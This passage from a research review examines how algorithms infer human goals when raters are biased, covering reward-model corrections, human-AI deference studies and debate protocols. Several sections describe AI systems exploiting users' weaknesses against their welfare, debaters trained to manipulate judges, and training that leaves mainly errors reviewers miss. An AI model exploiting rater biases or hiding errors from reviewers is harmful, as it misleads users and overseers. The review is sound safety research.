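The same reasoning applies to raters. If 57 per cent of them pick the longer of two answers, that figure alone can't show which answer is better. But if 69 per cent pick the longer answer when both are known to be equally good, the bias towards length is 0.8 in log odds. That is more than the 0.3 in the first comparison, so the longer answer there must be worse. This works only if length sways raters equally in both sets of comparisons. Shah and colleagues call their first assumption strong, because people probably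 use different rules of thumb in different tasks.

They tested the idea on simulated people moving through mazes with rewards on seven squares. Some planned perfectly. Others had a form of present bias, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged how likely they were to slip. Each type came in a consistent version and a version that also made random errors. A neural network then inferred their goals, and its score was the share of the available reward that someone would collect by planning perfectly for those goals. Averaging the published results over the six types gives:

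| Method | Consistent people | People who also make random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes random errors only | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the bias, with some goals known | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns the bias, starting from near-rationality | 87% | 86% |
| Network that learns the bias without either assumption | 3% | 3% |
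| Exact calculation instead of a network, with no bias learned | 96% | 48% |

Learning the bias gave the best overall results, but capturing systematic biases seems to explain only a limited part of that success. With consistent people, it did no better than assuming perfect rationality, even though five of the six types were biased. Shah and colleagues suspect that biased people usually still reached the best square, which was enough to reveal their goal. The gain was clearest for people who had both present bias and random errors. Their score was 99 per cent when some goals were known, compared with 76 per cent under the assumption of random errors only.

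The exact calculation did better with consistent people because a network only approximates planning. In 2019, Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Better networks could shrink the loss, but they would not fix the network that had neither extra assumption, because different combinations of goals and biases can explain the same behaviour. That network was the best of all at predicting what consistent people would do in new mazes. For the perfect planner, it got 72 per cent of moves right, against 64 per cent for the network that started from near-rationality. Yet the goals it inferred were almost worthless. Accurate predictions of behaviour, such as Centaur's, are therefore not evidence that a model has separated people's goals from their mistakes.

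Another approach is to allow for only a short list of errors. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models' choices in repeated games. Its equations include lapses, imprecise choices, planning only one step ahead, and a habit of repeating earlier actions. It estimates these errors together with the preferences, so that uncertainty about one carries over to the other. Any such method can misclassify an error as a preference if the error is not on its list.

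### When the model of the bias is wrong

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several kinds of bias and compared what an algorithm could learn about their goals using a correct model of the bias and using a wrong one. Treating a biased person as someone who only makes random errors could be worse than ignoring her behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a large one. An algorithm that assumes she considered both will infer that she values them about equally.

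In many cases, getting the type of bias right was enough, even if its assumed strength was wrong. Someone with a β of 0.7 skips a task that takes effort worth 6 today and brings a benefit worth 8 tomorrow. An algorithm that assumes no present bias will infer that the benefit is below 6, while one that assumes a β of 0.8 will infer that it is below 7.5, which is still wrong but closer. This is encouraging for psychology, since a directional finding at least gives the type of bias. But the type is not always enough. In the example of the longer answer, the algorithm needs the size of the bias to tell which answer is better.

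The damage a slightly wrong model of a person can do depends on the kind of error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved that in the worst case a tiny error can ruin the inference about what the person wants. Suppose a driver turns the wheel by exactly 12.31 degrees. A model of her could match the usual one at every other angle but treat this angle as a sign of the opposite goal. An algorithm using that model would draw the opposite conclusion from her turn, even though the two models agree about nearly everything she might do.

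Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived. They also proved that, if the probability of each action depends on a person's goals in a sufficiently regular way,

average squared error in the goals ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

where c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on goals. Improving the model then lowers the limit on the damage. They checked this with ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, and the algorithm had to infer where the landing pad was. People misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the algorithm's model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards a network trained to imitate these players, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

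The limit can still be too high to be reassuring. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the error in the model when its discount factor is wrong. With two possible actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.99 and a modelled one of 0.98, the formula allows an error of up to 200, on a scale where mistaking a certainty for a coin toss is an error of 0.7. The proof also depends on the assumption that the right model would identify the goals, which Armstrong and Mindermann dispute.

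Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate were more pessimistic about inferring goals from behaviour, which is known as inverse reinforcement learning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred goals are wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that even mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals. For example, suppose someone is indifferent between a pleasure worth 1 today and a holiday in 100 days. If the model uses a daily discount factor of 0.99, the inferred value of the holiday is 2.7, but with a factor of 0.98 it is 7.5.

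### Biases that reveal goals

A bias can make a person's preferences easier to learn if the algorithm models it correctly. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, whether it is slightly better or much better, so her choices show only how she ranks them. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person makes random errors, but fewer when one option is much better, so an algorithm can also infer from how often she errs how strongly she prefers the better option.

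Chan and colleagues found that systematic biases can help in the same way. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and an algorithm estimated which of four sets of goals she had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever her goals were, so the algorithm gave the true set a typical probability of 25 per cent, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the algorithm gave her true goals a typical probability of 50 per cent.

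In Chan and colleagues' simpler simulations, every bias they tried except the one based on prospect theory could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. But an algorithm needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from this. Chan and colleagues gave their algorithm such a model, and they didn't test it on real people.

### Finding a bias by intervening

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked whether an AI system could detect a user's bias by watching which options she chooses, without seeing the outcomes. Suppose an app works 60 per cent of the time, but its user mistakes half of its failures for successes and so thinks it works 80 per cent of the time. If she misjudges other apps in the same way, she will choose among them exactly as an unbiased user would if they really worked as often as she thinks. Biechy and colleagues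 proved that nobody can tell these two users apart from their choices alone, however many choices they observe. An observer who also saw the outcomes could, so recording whether the app worked may be enough to solve the problem.

They also modelled a confirmation bias in which people misread failures more often the more they trust an option. The probability of misreading resembles Rabin and Schrag's q, except that it grows with confidence. An observer can test for this bias by making a trusted option fail repeatedly, because a biased user will keep using it when an unbiased one would give up. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to classify about 95 per cent of users correctly, assuming half of them were biased. But the biased users in these simulations misread more than 99 per cent of the failures, and a weaker bias would be harder to detect.

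Biechy and colleagues accept that 16 failures would drive real users away, and they would prohibit faking outcomes. They have not tested the method on people, and it is still unknown whether just watching behaviour could reveal this second kind of bias.

### Inversion problems

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two colleagues, 2023) describes how the same difficulty arises in everyday products. Its hypothetical example is a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist crisps, so she used to buy only small bags. The pantry records how quickly she finishes them and orders larger bags. It accurately predicts what she will eat, but she ends up eating more crisps than she wants to.

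They call this an inversion problem, because the designer must infer a mental state from behaviour that doesn't directly measure it. They compare it to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to return. A submarine's crew can convert that time into a distance only because physicists have separately worked out how fast sound travels in water. An algorithm trained on radiologists' diagnoses has the same problem, because it learns their mistakes along with their expertise. One study suggests that errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no medical algorithm that corrects for fatigue. Developers usually don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

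An audit of Facebook found that its post-ranking algorithm placed posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors allowed for how interesting users found the content. Users said they valued posts by friends of their own race and other races equally. People choose new friends more deliberately than they react to posts, and the algorithm that suggests friends did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure increased the bias. This extra evidence suggests that the ranking algorithm had learned from users' quick, automatic reactions.

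The comparison with sonar is limited because a crew can eventually check whether there was a submarine where the sonar indicated, but nobody can check in the same way whether the owner really wants the crisps or the diet. Treating her deliberate choice as what she really wants is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a reasonable one here, since she herself chose to buy small bags.

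### Is it dangerous for a system to know people's biases?

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a system is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their values. A system with its own goals that knows only people's values has to offer them something they want in return for what it wants, whereas one that knows only their irrationalities can exploit these to get its way. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour.

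They illustrate this with a simulated system that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Let D be the squared distance between the video and her tastes, and E the squared distance between its tricks, such as cliffhangers, and her weaknesses. Then

chance that she watches to the end = e^(−D − E)

value to her of watching = 10 − 100 × D

A video with a D of 0.05 and an E of 0.5 is worth 5 to her and has a 58 per cent chance of holding her attention. A video with a D of 0.2 and an E of 0.05 is worth −10, because she would have been better off doing something else, but it has a 78 per cent chance of holding her attention, so the system picks it.

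A system given information on both users' tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish 77 per cent of videos and left them worse off by 2.4 a day. A system that began with only their tastes did less harm at first than one that began with only their weaknesses, but both moved towards the same harmful result as they learned the rest from what users watched.

The ranking follows from Gorman and Armstrong's model, in which tastes and weaknesses affect watching in exactly the same way but only tastes affect the user's welfare. A system that matches weaknesses was therefore bound to do more harm. The simulation also suggests that a system's aim matters more than its knowledge. Users gained about 3 a day when a system that knew everything about them chose the video they would like best. A system that started with no knowledge of their weaknesses learned them anyway, so withholding the information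 only delayed the harm.

It is also unclear how a system could learn values directly. Ratings and stated preferences are behaviour too, so a system needs some model of how people err to interpret them. Assuming that people are rational is one such model, and Chan and colleagues found that inferring values this way can be worse than not inferring them at all. The smart pantry has no model of self-control, and it harms its owner because it assumes that what she eats is what she wants.

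The warning applies more strongly to detailed profiles of individuals than to average biases. To correct a reward model for length, developers only need to know how much raters as a group favour long answers. Information about which users find cliffhangers hard to resist is unnecessary for that correction, and a system that tries to hold people's attention could use it against them.

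## What would a usable model of raters' bias require?

A measurement of how strongly raters prefer longer answers may hold only for the raters, tasks and working conditions studied. A model that developers could use more widely would have to predict how the bias changes when any of these change. It would also have to stay accurate after an AI system has learned from scores corrected with the model.

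### Turning a bias into a term

The simplest way to include a bias is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry equation for how raters choose between answers A and B:

log odds of picking A = κ × (reward of A − reward of B) + b × (feature of A − feature of B)

The feature might be a list or agreement with the user's opinion, and b is the size of the bias in log odds. If b is 0, the equation reduces to the usual one.

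Developers can use the term only if they can measure the feature in a new answer without asking raters. A program can count words or detect a list. Agreement is harder to measure because it depends on what the user believes as well as on the answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confidence-inducing answers even when those answers lead them to rely too much on the system. To add fluency to the equation, somebody would have to define it precisely enough for a program to score, then check that the scores predict which answers raters pick.

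The correction also depends on how the effect varies with the difference in length. If the effect is fixed, as the lawyers' choices suggested, the correction is 0.56 whether the difference is 50 words or 500. If it were proportional, with 0.56 for a difference of 200 words, the correction would be 0.14 for 50 words and 1.4 for 500. Distinguishing between the two requires an experiment that tests more than one difference in length.

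The estimate of b also needs a margin of error. If raters' picks put the longer of two answers ahead by 0.3, subtracting the lawyers' estimate of 0.56 makes the shorter answer the better one, but subtracting 0.2, the low end of their range, leaves the longer one ahead. If the range were 0.36 to 0.76, the shorter answer would be better at every value in it.

### Different raters, different conditions

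An average b can mislead when raters differ. Suppose half have a b of 0 and half have a b of 1.6, and a developer subtracts the average of 0.8 for length everywhere. If the unbiased raters judge the medical answers and the biased ones judge the legal answers, the AI system will learn to write medical answers that are too short and legal answers that are too long.

Working conditions can also change a bias. In the urn experiments, people gave the evidence nearly twice as much weight when experimenters paid them for accuracy as they did on average. A bias measured in volunteers may therefore be larger or smaller in professionals, or in people who earn more by working faster.

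Help from an AI system may matter even more. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI system was lying or whether an agent's plan was dangerous. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the group's. In the first condition, people worked alone. In the second, they saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a reason. In the third, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and suggested answers to those where its confidence was high.

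Overall accuracy barely changed. It was 62.5 per cent for people working alone, 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's help and 64.5 per cent with Gemini's. But the results look very different when we separate the questions that the AI system itself got right from those it got wrong:

| Questions | Groups working alone | Groups with that system's help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet was right | 76% correct | 84% correct |
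| Sonnet was wrong | 37% correct | 21% correct |
| Gemini was right | 78% correct | 89% correct |
| Gemini was wrong | 36% correct | 22% correct |

People who had help agreed with the AI system more often, whether it was right or wrong. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) had warned that an overall gain can hide a loss in the cases where the system is wrong.

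The figures don't support describing this deference with a single number. In log odds, accuracy with Sonnet's help was 0.46 higher when Sonnet was right and 0.80 lower when it was wrong. With Gemini's help, accuracy was 0.86 higher when Gemini was right and 0.71 lower when it was wrong. These figures are rough, partly because the table sorts questions by the answers the systems gave in a separate test. On two sets of questions, the systems could search the web in that test but not when they were helping people. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparisons don't prove that the help caused the changes.

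People often failed to choose the right answer even when they could see it. In a test about detecting lies, people who picked from a list of Sonnet's answers chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right. They could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one. In a test about dangerous plans, people with help recognised fewer of the dangerous plans but more of the safe ones. Help seems to have made them more inclined to call any plan safe, which is a shift in criterion in signal detection theory. Some forms of assistance also made people much slower without making them more accurate.

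### When the AI system chooses what raters see

Even a model that met all these conditions could fail once developers used it in training, because training changes the answers that raters see. Suppose a corrected reward model is right on average, but its score for any one answer is typically too high or too low by about 0.2. If an AI system writes 1,000 equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be overrated by about 0.65. Checking the scores of randomly chosen answers would not reveal the problem, since their average error is still zero.

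*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. Many of the tasks have no clear standard of success, and people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. If developers train a system to win human approval on such tasks, the errors that remain will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

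For example, suppose a system makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, and each round of training teaches the system to avoid the errors they caught:

| Rounds of training | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 76% |
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 24% |

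The training has cut the total number of errors from 100 to about 14, but reviewers now find only about three of them. Anyone who assumes that reviewers still catch 76 per cent will conclude that they missed one, when they missed about ten. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but the 76 per cent estimate no longer applies to the errors they are now checking for.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no person would. For instance, an AI system doing research might name a test for deceptive behaviour "scheming_test.py", and so reveal its purpose to the system being tested. A model of bias based on ordinary human mistakes would have no feature for this kind of mistake.

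Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, and nobody knows how quickly such errors would accumulate in practice. If they are right, developers would have to measure raters' biases again on the trained system's own answers, and keep doing so as training continued. Developers would also need tasks for which someone knows the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge easily but other people can't, and research problems solved too recently for the AI system to have learned the solutions.

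### What measuring a bias would cost

The most direct way to measure b is to show raters pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the feature. The log odds of picking the answer with the feature are then b. If raters make n independent picks and choose that answer with probability p, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

When choices are close to even, p is about ½ and this comes to 2/√n. A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 400 comparisons and gives a 95 per cent range of about ±0.2. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Strong biases also require more comparisons, because raters rarely pick the unpopular answer. If 95 per cent of raters pick the same answer, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2,100 comparisons.

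A developer who wants a separate estimate of a single bias for each combination of ten types of task and five groups of raters needs 50 estimates. At 400 comparisons each, that is 20,000 comparisons. Shi and colleagues paid people $15 for about an hour's work. At that rate, and with three minutes per comparison, the raters would cost $15,000. If each judgement instead required the kind of research for which Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 a question, the cost would be $350,000, which a large AI company could still afford.

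The formula understates how many picks are needed if each rater makes many. Suppose raters' values of b typically differ from the average by 0.5. With 20 raters making 20 picks each, the standard error of the average is 0.15 instead of 0.1, because 20 people may not represent the whole group. Having 400 raters make one pick each would avoid this, but then we couldn't measure how much raters differ. Even with 20 picks from one rater, the estimate of that rater's b has a standard error of about 0.45, nearly as large as the typical difference of 0.5.

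Biases can also interact. For example, a list may impress raters less when the answer is already long. To test this, a researcher has to compare the effect of a list in long answers with its effect in short ones. The difference between two estimates is less certain than either estimate, so measuring the interaction with a standard error of 0.1 takes 800 comparisons of each kind, or 1,600 in total. If the interaction is half as large as the bias, measuring it with the same relative precision takes 6,400 comparisons, or 320,000 for all fifty combinations of tasks and raters.

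Ten features form 45 pairs that might interact. A researcher can vary all ten in one experiment and use the same picks to study every pair, so she need not collect 45 times as many comparisons. But this works only if she can ignore interactions among three or more features. Ten features that are each present or absent can occur in 1,024 combinations, far too many to test each one thoroughly. She also needs fewer comparisons if she assumes that biases are similar across similar tasks and raters. However, parameters measured in one setting have often predicted behaviour poorly in another, so she would need to check that assumption too.

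Finding equally good answers is harder than paying for comparisons. If the longer answers in an experiment are better by 0.2, the estimate of b will be 0.2 too high, however many raters take part. Shi and colleagues had a related problem, because they needed questions that neither people nor AI systems found easy but that had reliable answers. They considered more than forty existing sets of questions and kept eight, requiring at least 90 per cent of the official answers to be correct.

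### Limiting the damage without measuring each bias

Developers might not need to measure each bias if they could design a training procedure that works as long as raters don't make too many errors. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have proposed such a procedure for debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges who is right.

They describe the human judge as a function, H, from questions to probability distributions over answers. If 70 per cent of judges would answer yes to a question, H gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. A procedure, M, settles a hard question by asking H a large number of simpler ones and combining the answers. This would take too long in full, so the debate lets the judge skip most of the steps. The basic requirement is that

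M(H) is safe

where H is the judge as people actually are, with all their errors. M can deal with noise by repeating a question, but where H is systematically wrong, M has to reach its conclusion by way of other questions.

That is a lot to ask of a procedure. The researchers therefore start from one that would be safe if judges made only random errors, and add an assumption about the rest:

probability that H is wrong about a question drawn from μ ≤ ε

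Here μ (mu) is a distribution that gives how often each question comes up, and ε (epsilon) is a small number such as 1 per cent. Nobody has to know which questions the judges get wrong, or in which direction.

The proposed change to the debate uses this assumption. Suppose Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions, up to a share ε of those in μ, and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any such set.

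Suppose ε is 1 per cent and each question in Alice's argument makes up 0.1 per cent of μ. Bob can then overrule the judge on ten questions. If Alice has a single chain of reasoning, he can break it by overruling the judge on one question. To be sure of winning, she needs eleven chains, no two of which share a question. If every question in her argument made up 2 per cent of μ, Bob couldn't overrule the judge on any of them, and one chain would be enough.

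The result depends on the choice of μ. Judges may correctly answer 99 per cent of the questions people normally ask, while skilled debaters steer every debate towards the other 1 per cent. This is the selection problem again. Developers could define μ as the questions that come up in debates, which they can observe. But those questions change as the debaters improve, so an old estimate of ε may no longer apply.

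The rule can also stop true claims from winning. If a claim concerns one obscure computer program, every question about the program is rare, and Bob may be able to overrule the judge on all of them. The debate would then be no help in deciding whether the program works, although no false claim would win.

In practice, Bob's set of questions could also be far too long to write down. The researchers suggest saving a copy of Bob before the debate starts and asking it, whenever a question comes up, whether he would overrule the judge. The copy starts afresh for every question, so it can't adapt its choices to the debate, and developers can test it on random questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But the copy would have to plan a great deal in advance, and the researchers have not shown what happens when debaters have limited ability.

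Psychologists would still have to supply ε. If judges answer 300 randomly chosen questions without an error, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident that they are wrong about at most 1 per cent of questions. This test would take far less work than measuring biases one by one, though several people would have to answer each question to separate bias from noise. Finding judges that reliable would be harder. The groups in Shi and colleagues' study were wrong about 37.5 per cent of their questions when they worked alone. Those questions were deliberately difficult, so a debate would have to break problems into much easier ones.

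Where nobody knows the right answers, researchers could compare ordinary judges with teams of experts who have much more time. Another suggestion is to raise ε until the AI system stops making progress on useful work, then reduce it a little. This would show how much error developers can guard against without stopping that progress, but not how much error judges make.

Developers could also combine the two approaches by correcting for the biases they have measured, such as a preference for longer responses, and using ε to allow for errors they don't know about.

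### What researchers are trying to find out

In 2019, when AI systems could not yet hold a serious debate, Irving and Askell proposed studying debate with people in all the roles (*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*). They suspected that debate would help good judges overcome their biases but worsen the biases of poor judges, and they did not know which group most people belonged to. They wanted social scientists to find out whether one can identify good judges, whether training improves them, and whether people who judge well in one subject also judge well in others.

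In an informal debate they ran, two experts argued about a computer science question in front of a layperson. She misunderstood the question, the honest expert never noticed, and she believed the expert who was lying.

Irving and Askell did not expect to need exact figures for everything. If experiments showed that one form of debate is reliably better than another, that result might hold for future AI systems even if the measured accuracy did not. They also pointed out that developers have more freedom than psychologists who study everyday life, because developers can train or replace their raters. Even so, they thought aligning a very capable system might take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions.

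A more recent proposal would apply signal detection theory to the judges. As well as picking a winner, they would mark each statement in a debate as true or false and say how sure they were. Their answers would give separate measures of how well a judge tells true statements from false ones (d′) and how reluctant she is to accept statements as true (c). Suppose a judge accepts 84 per cent of true statements and 50 per cent of false ones, which gives a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5. After hearing a more persuasive debater, she accepts 93 and 69 per cent. If half the statements are true, her accuracy has fallen from 67 to 62 per cent. Her d′ is still 1 but her c has fallen to −1, so she is less accurate only because she has become more willing to believe what she hears.

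The proposal would train one debater on the psychological experiments used for Centaur, so that it learned to exploit biases. Another AI system would warn the judge about manipulative statements. Its author doubts whether the debater would learn to deceive people this way, and whether the other system could recognise manipulation in ordinary prose.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* sets out a research agenda that takes up several of Irving and Askell's questions. It assumes that each AI output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover, and that the AI system knows more about the task than its raters do. It asks whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to confident raters, combined several people's judgements, let raters discuss their choices or gave them more time. Most of these questions are about which procedure reduces raters' errors overall. Answering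 them would help developers, but would not produce a value of b for any particular bias.

Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, and his co-authors come closer to asking for such a model. Their paper *AI alignment is a human problem* lists biased and context-sensitive judgement among five main weaknesses of human supervision. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a plan for a half-day workshop published in the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 proceedings, they ask what human feedback measures and how to correct it for bias. They present no data, but note that researchers have rarely applied the literature on anchoring and similar effects to judgements of open-ended text. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's account of Irving's October 2025 talk, adds that automation does not remove the problem, because researchers themselves still check samples of the data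 and the AI system's answers.

Results so far give little support to the idea that confidence can show whether to trust people or an AI system. Shi and colleagues, whose funders include Coefficient Giving, tested rules for choosing between the AI system's answer and the human group's, mostly based on how confident each was. People and AI systems often made different mistakes, so choosing well between them could have improved accuracy considerably. Sonnet alone was right 65.3 per cent of the time, and always knowing whether to trust Sonnet or the unassisted group would have raised this to 78 per cent.

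Yet across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and sources, even the rules that did best in hindsight were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using only the better of the two sources. One reason is that agreement within a group was a weak sign of accuracy. Given one correct and one incorrect group answer, the correct one had more agreement only about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. People who had Gemini's help also became more confident, so the rules chose their answers more often, with no clear gain in accuracy.

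Shi and colleagues recommend testing whether raters do better when they see evidence without the AI system's conclusion, or when they commit to a judgement before seeing its advice. To protect participants' privacy, the team has not released the individual ratings, so other researchers can't yet use them to estimate how much each rater deferred to the AI.
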